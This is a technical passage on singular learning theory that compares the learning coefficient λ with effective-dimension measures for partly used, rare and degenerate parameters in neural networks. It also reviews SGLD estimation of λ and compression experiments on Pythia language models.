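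At a million data points, the extra loss is 50 and the saving is 25, so the posterior favours keeping the unit. Without the discount, the saving would be (11/2) log n = 76, and we would wrongly conclude that Bayesian learning drops it. The loss and the saving are equal when the unit has fired about 41 times, at roughly 410,000 data points. The undiscounted formula puts this point at about 1.6 million. If the unit is expected to fire less than once, the loss and the saving are both small, and the posterior doesn't strongly favour either keeping or dropping it.

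Suppose a weak tanh unit has ten inputs, one output, an average squared activity of one half and an outgoing weight a = 0.01. Disconnecting it means keeping the outgoing weight near zero, which takes as many bits as keeping it near 0.01, so the saving comes only from the ten incoming weights. With n = one million data points, disconnecting the unit saves 5 log(na²) = 23 and adds 25 to the loss. These figures are too close to show which option is better, because the estimates leave out constant factors.

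### Three kinds of partial use

"Partly used" can mean that a parameter matters rarely or weakly, that small changes to it have only a higher-order effect, or that the data constrain it only in combination with other parameters. The table compares a simple example of each with an ordinary weight.

| Weight | Excess loss | Bits at 10,000 data points | Bits at a million | Bits at a billion | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
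| Ordinary | w² | 6.6 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 1/2 |
| Rare or weak | w²/10,000 | about 0 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 1/2 |
| Higher-order | w⁴ | 3.3 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 1/4 |
| Shared (two weights together) | (w₁ + w₂)² | 6.6 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 1/2 |

A weight that is used rarely or weakly saves at most 6.6 bits, which is a shrinking share of the total as the number of data points, n, grows. Higher-order use, as in duplicated units and error-corrected bits, halves the number of bits needed at every n. The rare weight needs fewer bits than the higher-order one up to 100 million data points, and more beyond that.

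When two weights share a use, neither takes fewer bits by itself. If w₁ is fixed, w₂ takes the full 10 bits at a million data points. Assigning half the bits to each weight would only be an accounting convention, as would dividing the bits among the hundred tanh units that can cancel one another's output.

Shared use has an exact counterpart in programs. If a program reads two stored bits and uses only whether they are equal, two of the four combinations work, so the two bits together count as one. Higher-order use has no counterpart in ordinary program text, where a bit is either right or wrong.

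### A branch that rarely runs

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) notes that the code length of a function doesn't depend on the data. So if a program needs a 500-bit branch for one input in 10,000, the branch still counts as 500 bits.

But someone who only wants to describe a particular data set can drop the branch and list the exceptions. If the answers are yes or no, the list only needs to identify the data points the shorter program gets wrong. With a million data points there are about 100 exceptions, and listing them takes about 1,470 bits, so the branch is worth keeping. With 100,000 data points there are about ten exceptions, the list takes 144 bits, and dropping the branch is better. The break-even point is about 34 exceptions, or 340,000 data points.

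This is the same kind of choice as keeping a rare unit or accepting the extra loss. In both cases, the penalty for leaving something out grows in proportion to n. But the branch takes 500 bits from the start, while the rare unit's eleven parameters take 18 bits when it has fired ten times, 37 after a hundred and 55 after a thousand. Rounding could similarly shorten any numbers written in the branch, but not its instructions.

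### Counting at a chosen loss

Since λ doesn't show these discounts, several authors have proposed parameter counts for finite data. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq et al.) measures the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at a chosen ε, whereas λ is the limit of that slope as ε goes to zero. The effective parameter count is twice the slope at the chosen ε, or 2λ(ε).

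They also replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and the original one on the training data. The original network is always a minimum of this loss, even if training stopped early. Two networks with the same training loss but different predictions no longer count as equivalent.

The paper's example is a parameter with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. For ε well above c⁴, the fourth-order term dominates and λ(ε) is 1/4. For ε well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) is 1/2. (The paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4), which appears to be a slip.) With c = 0.1, the crossover is at ε = 0.0001. If a parameter's loss is only approximately fourth-order, its λ(ε) may therefore seem fixed at 1/4 but rise to 1/2 with more data.

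For the rare weight, λ(ε) is 0 when ε is above ρ and 1/2 when ε is below it. At ε = 1/n with a million data points, the weight counts as fully used even though it takes only a third of the usual bits, because a slope measures how many bits the next reduction in ε will take. The total number of bits comes from adding up the slopes over all larger values of ε.

The same approach covers ReLU units that fire on almost the same inputs. The paper treats them as approximately synchronised if their activity differs meaningfully on only a few data points. Mixing such units raises the loss only slightly, and whether the mixing counts as a free direction depends on ε.

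How to choose ε is an open problem. Bushnaq et al. suggest choosing it to suit the question. For several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, for instance, ε could be about as large as the variation between them.

The choice also arises in estimates of the local learning coefficient, where the sampling settings determine the scale. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, prove that, under certain conditions, these estimates are insensitive to weak patterns in the data. They describe the inverse temperature β, which multiplies the loss during sampling, as a kind of resolution dial. As β increases, rarer word pairs begin to affect the estimate.

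A weight with K = ρw² shows how this works. The sampler also includes a penalty (s/2)w² that keeps it near the solution. The average of w² over the samples is then 1/(2nβρ + s), and the weight contributes

½ · nβρ / (nβρ + s/2)

to the estimate. For a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10 and s = 300. With these settings a weight contributes half its full amount only if ρ, which here stands for curvature of any origin, is 15. A weight with ρ = 1/10,000 contributes practically nothing.

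I wouldn't rely on their theorem for real networks yet. At these settings, it requires the gradient of the loss to change by less than 30 per unit of distance. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of this rate for large language models, but they cite a trained image classifier where it was about 150.

### An effective dimension that depends on the amount of data

Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, count the total instead of the slope. They ask how many cubes with sides of about 1/√n would cover the parameter space, where distances are measured using the Fisher information matrix. This matrix describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. Near a perfect solution, it equals the matrix of second derivatives of K.

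If the matrix is the same everywhere, with eigenvalues s₁, …, s_d scaled so that their average is 1, the effective dimension is

Σ log(1 + n·sᵢ/2π) / log(n/2π).

In general, to compute the effective dimension, one first averages the square root of a determinant over the parameter space. Eigenvalues far below 2π/n add almost nothing to the effective dimension. Each eigenvalue above 2π/n adds a fraction that approaches 1 as n grows, though slowly when the eigenvalues differ widely. In a simulation with 55 parameters, the effective dimension came close to 55 only when n was very large.

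A more recent alternative, the effective Fisher dimension in *Fisher Width* (2026), is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, and it doesn't involve n. The table applies these measures to a model with two weights, one that matters on every input and one that matters on one input in 10,000.

| Data points n | 2λ | 2λ(ε) at ε = 1/n | Effective dimension | Effective Fisher dimension |
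|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.13 | 1.0 |
| A million | 2 | 2.0 | 1.35 | 1.0 |
| A billion | 2 | 2.0 | 1.59 | 1.0 |

The effective dimension comes closest to the number of bits measured in units of an ordinary weight, which is 1.33 at a million data points. It can exceed 1 for a single used weight because of the scaling, and it can fall as n rises, as Berezniuk and colleagues point out. The effective Fisher dimension counts the rare weight as 1/10,000 of a parameter however much data there is, so it can't reflect the fact that the learner eventually uses that weight in full.

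*The power of quantum neural networks* (2020) shows that as n grows, the effective dimension approaches the highest rank the Fisher matrix reaches anywhere in the parameter space. This limit doesn't reflect effects that parameters have on the output beyond first order. If the output is w² and the correct output is zero, K behaves like w⁴ and 2λ is 1/2, but the effective dimension tends to 1 because the Fisher matrix has rank 1 everywhere except at w = 0. For a hundred redundant tanh units with one input and one output, the limit is 200, whereas 2λ is 10.

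*Effective dimension of machine learning models* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) restricts the average to a small ball around a trained solution. It also changes the multiplier of the eigenvalues from n/2π to γn/(2π log n), where γ is an adjustable constant. For a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained on MNIST, the count rose from 23,474 at n = 500,000 to 33,933 at n = 10 million. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so n here is a chosen scale, not the actual amount of data. The choice of γ matters just as much. Abbas and colleagues set it to 0.003, which at n = 500,000 reduces the multiplier from about 80,000 to 18.

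They also prove a bound on the gap between training and test error. Datres, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Two-Scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models*, object that the proof rules out models with surplus parameters by assuming that the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix stay away from zero. Their own measure, a weighted average of the full parameter count and a version of the effective dimension, avoids this assumption. But their bound requires a weight of at least two thirds on the parameter count, so each parameter of a dead unit still counts as at least two thirds of a parameter. That makes the measure unsuitable for finding free parameters, though it may still be useful for bounding errors.

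Researchers still use the effective dimension for quantum circuits. In *A Quantum-Classical Surrogate Model for the Collision Operator* (2026), it usually grew more slowly than the number of parameters as the circuits became deeper.

The effect of the choice of scale depends on how the eigenvalues are spread. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with a 7,154-parameter image network trained on 10,000 examples. With real MNIST data, the eigenvalues fell rapidly to small values, so moving the cutoff would change the count. With random labels or random images, the eigenvalues hardly fell, so nearly every parameter would count under any reasonable cutoff.

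### Units that wake on new inputs

A unit that never fires on the training data may still fire on rare inputs. If it fires on one input in a million, there is a 37% chance that it stays silent on all of a million random training examples. A count based on those examples, such as one that uses the behavioural loss, then treats all its weights as free. λ depends on the true data distribution, so it counts the same weights as used.

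The discount is only valid as long as the unit remains rare. After training, the posterior leaves the rare weight with an average squared error of 1/(2nρ). If the unit later fires on a fraction ρ′ of the inputs, the expected excess loss from this weight is

ρ′/(2nρ).

On the training distribution, ρ′ equals ρ and the loss per weight is 1/(2n), the same as for any quadratic parameter. But if the unit fired on one input in 10,000 during training and now fires on one in ten, the loss is a thousand times larger. With a million data points, it rises from 0.0000005 to 0.0005 per weight.

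If a unit was silent throughout training, the data don't constrain its weights, so they depend on the prior or the training method. Weight decay helps, as it does with silent directions in a layer, because it shrinks the unit's weights, which keeps its output small if it fires on a new input.

A correct branch in a program, by contrast, works just as well if it starts to run on every tenth input. A list of exceptions used in its place would cover only the data points already seen, so it would not help with new ones.

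## Measured degeneracy and compression in trained networks

In a trained network nobody knows in advance which parameters are free, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They can check the estimate by compressing the network, because a network with many unneeded parameters should lose little accuracy when its description gets shorter. In language models, estimates of λ and resistance to compression rise together during training. However, the relation is closest when the network is compressed by rounding its weights, which removes no parameters.

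### Estimating λ by sampling

The method starts at a trained solution w* and measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the parameters wander randomly around it. The sampler should visit each setting w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (s/2)·|w − w*|²),

where L(w) is the average loss on n data points, β is the inverse temperature, and the term with s pulls the samples back towards w*. The estimate is

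λ ≈ nβ · (average loss over the samples − loss at w*).

The volume law explains why this works. Settings with excess loss up to ε fill a volume proportional to ε^λ, so those with excess loss close to ε have a density proportional to ε^(λ−1). If we weight this density by e^(−nβε), the average of ε is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. This calculation ignores the pull towards w* and the logarithmic factor. The weights of a dead unit can vary within the dead region without raising the loss, so they add nothing to the estimate.

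Watanabe proved that with β = 1/log n the estimate is correct on average when n is large. His result assumes exact sampling, which is too slow for large networks. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) instead. Each step moves the parameters slightly downhill on a small random batch of data, pulls them towards w* and adds random noise. One step takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training.

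The step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't get far enough from w* and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the sampler diverge. Too strong a pull towards w* outweighs the loss, while too weak a pull can let the sampler drift to settings with lower loss than w*, which makes the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues recommend discarding all samples from before the loss levels off, and they discarded the first 90% in their own experiments.

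### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are the largest networks for which theory gives λ exactly. Lau and colleagues compared estimates of λ with the exact values for 545 random networks, with 2 to 40 hidden layers and from about a thousand to about 100 million parameters. They gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of having its rank reset at random, so the test included degeneracy from low rank. The estimates were close to the exact values at all sizes. They were also accurate for solutions found by gradient descent.

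The test has some limits. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each size class, which requires a way to tell good settings from bad ones, and some samplers still diverged. The theory gives the smallest λ among all perfect solutions, but the estimate is for one randomly chosen solution, and Lau and colleagues don't know whether the two values always agree.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains why there is no general guarantee that SGLD samples correctly. Existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss grows far from the solution. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast for these proofs. Earlier work had proved that a simpler version of the algorithm, which uses all the data at every step, diverges under such growth. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore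 test samplers only on whether they recover the known local coefficient. Of the five samplers they tested, the best was a version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each parameter.

For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes from checking whether estimates of λ are consistent. Furman and Lau took a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units and compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full data set at every step. The two samplers' estimates agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 points. The estimate also stayed the same when they rescaled adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, provided that they adjusted the step sizes to match. Both samplers could still share an error, which nobody can check until someone derives exact values of λ for deep nonlinear networks.

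### Description length for degenerate models

The two-part message, in which a sender transmits the network and then the data, comes from the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, the best model is the one that makes the total message shortest. In the classical version, different parameter settings always give different predictions, and the sender can round the parameters to a grid. Urdshals and colleagues change how the sender specifies a model in order to reach an excess length of λ log n for degenerate models.

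The sender and receiver first agree on a finite list of predictors such that everything the network can compute is within ε of some predictor on the list. They then give each predictor a code word whose length is minus the logarithm of the fraction of parameter settings, by volume, that come within ε of that predictor, so a predictor that many settings approximate gets a short code word. If ε is proportional to 1/n, the imprecision adds only a bounded amount to the rest of the message.

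The proof assumes that the data points are independent, that the network can represent their true distribution, and that every outcome has at least some fixed minimum probability. The words in a text depend on each other, so Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one data point.

Nobody could use this code for a large network, because it requires the volumes. To connect the theorem with practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues give a rougher argument. Rounding d parameters to a grid with spacing h amounts to choosing a cell of volume h^d. If that volume may be at most the volume of near-perfect settings, about ε^λ, then

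bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

But a cube doesn't always fit into a region of the same volume. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights between −1 and 1, K is the sum of the squared errors of 100 of them, and the other 900 are free. Then λ is 50, and for ε = 0.000001 the formula gives one bit per weight. Rounding to a grid with spacing h adds an average of h²/12 to K for each of the 100 weights that matter, so h can be at most about 0.00035. That takes 12.5 bits per weight, and a uniform grid uses just as many for each of the 900 free weights. The formula's figure therefore applies to a code that takes advantage of the free weights, which ordinary rounding doesn't do.

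### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed to become unstable.

For most methods, the score is the amount of compression that raises the loss by 0.5 per token. This is a large increase, after which the model typically gives the correct next token only 61% of the probability it gave before. Urdshals and colleagues chose 0.5 because the loss curves for rounding bend sharply near that point, and other tolerances gave curves of similar shape.

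The quantisation experiments round every weight to one of about n_q evenly spaced values between −m and m, after searching for the m that gives the lowest loss. The critical n_q is the smallest number that keeps the loss increase within 0.5. The factorisation experiments replace the weight matrices in selected layers with products of thinner matrices, dropping the smallest singular values, and record the share of parameters that remains. They skip the first and last layers and never factorise two consecutive layers. Other experiments add random noise to the weights, either of the same size for all weights or in proportion to each weight.

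For pruning, they removed attention heads at random and retrained the rest for 1,000 steps. They didn't compare the resulting loss curves with λ because the curves were so uneven.

| Method | Score | Relation to the estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, best m | Critical n_q | Linear over selected checkpoints, R² of at least 0.98 |
| Quantisation, m equal to the largest weight | Critical n_q | Rises, but less linearly |
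| Factorisation | Share of parameters kept | Mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
| Proportional noise | Noise tolerated | Mostly falls |
| Noise of equal size | Noise tolerated | No simple pattern |
| Pruning of heads | None | Not compared |

An R² of 0.98 means that a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the critical n_q. Each model has its own fit, which leaves out the checkpoints that don't lie on the line. Quantisation failed altogether for the 14-million-parameter and 70-million-parameter models at step 90,000.

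The estimate of λ and the critical n_q both increase with training, which weakens the evidence from the high R². Plots of the critical n_q against the training step have much the same shape as plots against λ, so the fits don't show that λ predicts compressibility any better than training time does. A stronger test would compare networks with the same amount of training and the same loss but different estimates of λ.

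The fits also don't test the formula for bits per parameter. The number of bits is log₂ n_q, so the formula predicts a linear relation between λ and log₂ n_q, but the fitted lines use n_q itself. The sizes don't match either, because the estimates of λ are only in the hundreds. With λ = 500, a billion parameters and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per parameter.

Urdshals and colleagues call their estimates for large networks unrealistic. The theoretical value, β = 1/log n, didn't give stable results, so they used nβ = 30 and s = 300. With a million data points, the theoretical value would make nβ about 72,000. They ran 100 or 200 sampling steps per chain, whereas Lau and colleagues used 10,000 to 50,000 for linear networks. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, sampled with the same settings, and assume that any bias stays roughly constant.

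### Coarser weights or fewer parameters

Quantisation stores every weight more coarsely, whether it is used or free. Factorisation removes parameters, but it saves space only if it drops many directions. Two thin factors hold fewer numbers than a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix only if its rank is below 500. Dropping singular values of exactly zero changes nothing, but dropping small nonzero ones discards directions that the network uses. Pruning can remove a dead unit or an unneeded head completely. But Urdshals and colleagues chose the heads at random, and retraining moves the network to a different solution, so the result is weak evidence about free parameters at the original one.

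The best correlation therefore comes from a method that cannot exploit free parameters. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose K is a sum of terms ρᵢwᵢ², where wᵢ is the error in one weight. Rounding with spacing h raises the loss by h²/12 times the sum of the ρᵢ. With nβ = 30 and s = 300, a weight adds half its full amount to the estimate of λ when ρ is 5, but only about 0.1ρ when ρ is much smaller than 5. If most weights have such small ρ, the estimate is also proportional to the sum of the ρᵢ. Both measures would then rise whenever the used weights became more sensitive, even if the network had no free parameters.

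This can't be the whole explanation, because noise of equal size σ would raise the loss by σ² times the same sum, so the tolerated σ should fall steadily as the estimate of λ rises. Urdshals and colleagues found no such simple pattern. They suspect that changes in the size of the weights during training affect this test. A sum of squares may also be a poor approximation when the loss rises by as much as 0.5.

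Compressibility differs from Kolmogorov complexity too. A compressed file and its decoder together form a program, so their combined length is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the compressed network. The shortest program may be far shorter. If a pseudorandom generator had produced all the weights from a 64-bit seed, the generator and seed would fully describe the network, but rounding and factorisation would save almost nothing. The compressed network also computes a different function from the original, since its loss is higher.

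### Separating dead, duplicate and low-rank parts

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated λ before and after removing a single kind of redundancy from a trained network, whether dead units, duplicates or low-rank matrices. In theory, deleting a dead unit should leave λ unchanged, while deleting a disconnected unit, or the spare hidden units of a linear network that computes a low-rank matrix, should lower it.

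In the closest work, *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) counted parameter directions instead of estimating λ. They trained ReLU students with 3 to 20 hidden units to imitate a random teacher with 10. For each student, they found the directions in which small changes affect the output most. They then rebuilt the weights from only the top k directions and looked for the smallest k that kept the error within a chosen tolerance.

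Each hidden unit has 21 parameters. Adding one raised k by about 10.8 up to the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 beyond it, so most of the parameters in surplus units hardly mattered at that tolerance. But when Matveev and colleagues pruned individual weights or whole units without retraining, the number of parameters they had to keep still grew with the student's width.

This is evidence against dead or disconnected units as the main source of the redundancy. Removing such units does not increase the loss, so if they had made up the surplus, removing whole units would have brought every wide student down to about the same size. Removing one of two duplicates changes the output unless the other's outgoing weights increase to compensate. When Matveev and colleagues removed whole units and recomputed the best outgoing weights after each removal, the number of parameters left did stop growing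 with the student's width. The surplus units therefore seem to have been duplicates or units whose outputs were nearly linear combinations of one another. However, the inputs were Gaussian, which makes dead units unlikely, and there was no weight decay to push unneeded weights to zero.

The levelling off also depends on the tolerance. At strict tolerances, k kept growing with the student's width, because many directions with small effects began to matter. For networks trained on MNIST, with 32 to 160 units in each of two hidden layers, k grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters even at the looser tolerances.

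The 2023 post *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* estimates λ for networks that learned to add numbers modulo a prime. The largest network had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but its estimate was only slightly higher, so most of the additional parameters added little to λ. A commenter asked how much of the degeneracy came from dead neurons, or from "mostly dead" ones that activate on only a tiny fraction of the training set. The post doesn't count either kind, and its estimates are equally consistent with dead units, duplicate units or work shared among units.

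### Bayesian sampling and gradient training

Gradient descent finds the solution, but the sampler then explores its neighbourhood as a Bayesian learner would. The estimate can therefore be accurate without explaining why training ended there. Urdshals and colleagues point to a toy network in which the loss falls as λ rises, both when a Bayesian learner receives more data and when gradient descent takes more steps. The theory explains this pattern for the Bayesian learner, but it has only been observed for gradient descent.

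Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates of λ and higher accuracy on new images, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. This fits the idea that gradient training can favour degenerate solutions. But a Bayesian posterior has no learning rate or batch size, so Bayesian theory alone can't predict these differences.

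Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling treat dead units differently. If a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer is dead on all the training data, the gradient for each of its weights is zero, so gradient descent without weight decay leaves those weights unchanged. A Bayesian sampler would keep moving them, sometimes out of the dead region and back, and the share of samples in which the unit was dead would reflect the volume of that region. In a network trained by gradient descent, the number of dead units depends on the initial weights and on the training steps that switched units off. Counting dead units therefore can't show by itself that training favors solutions with more free parameters.
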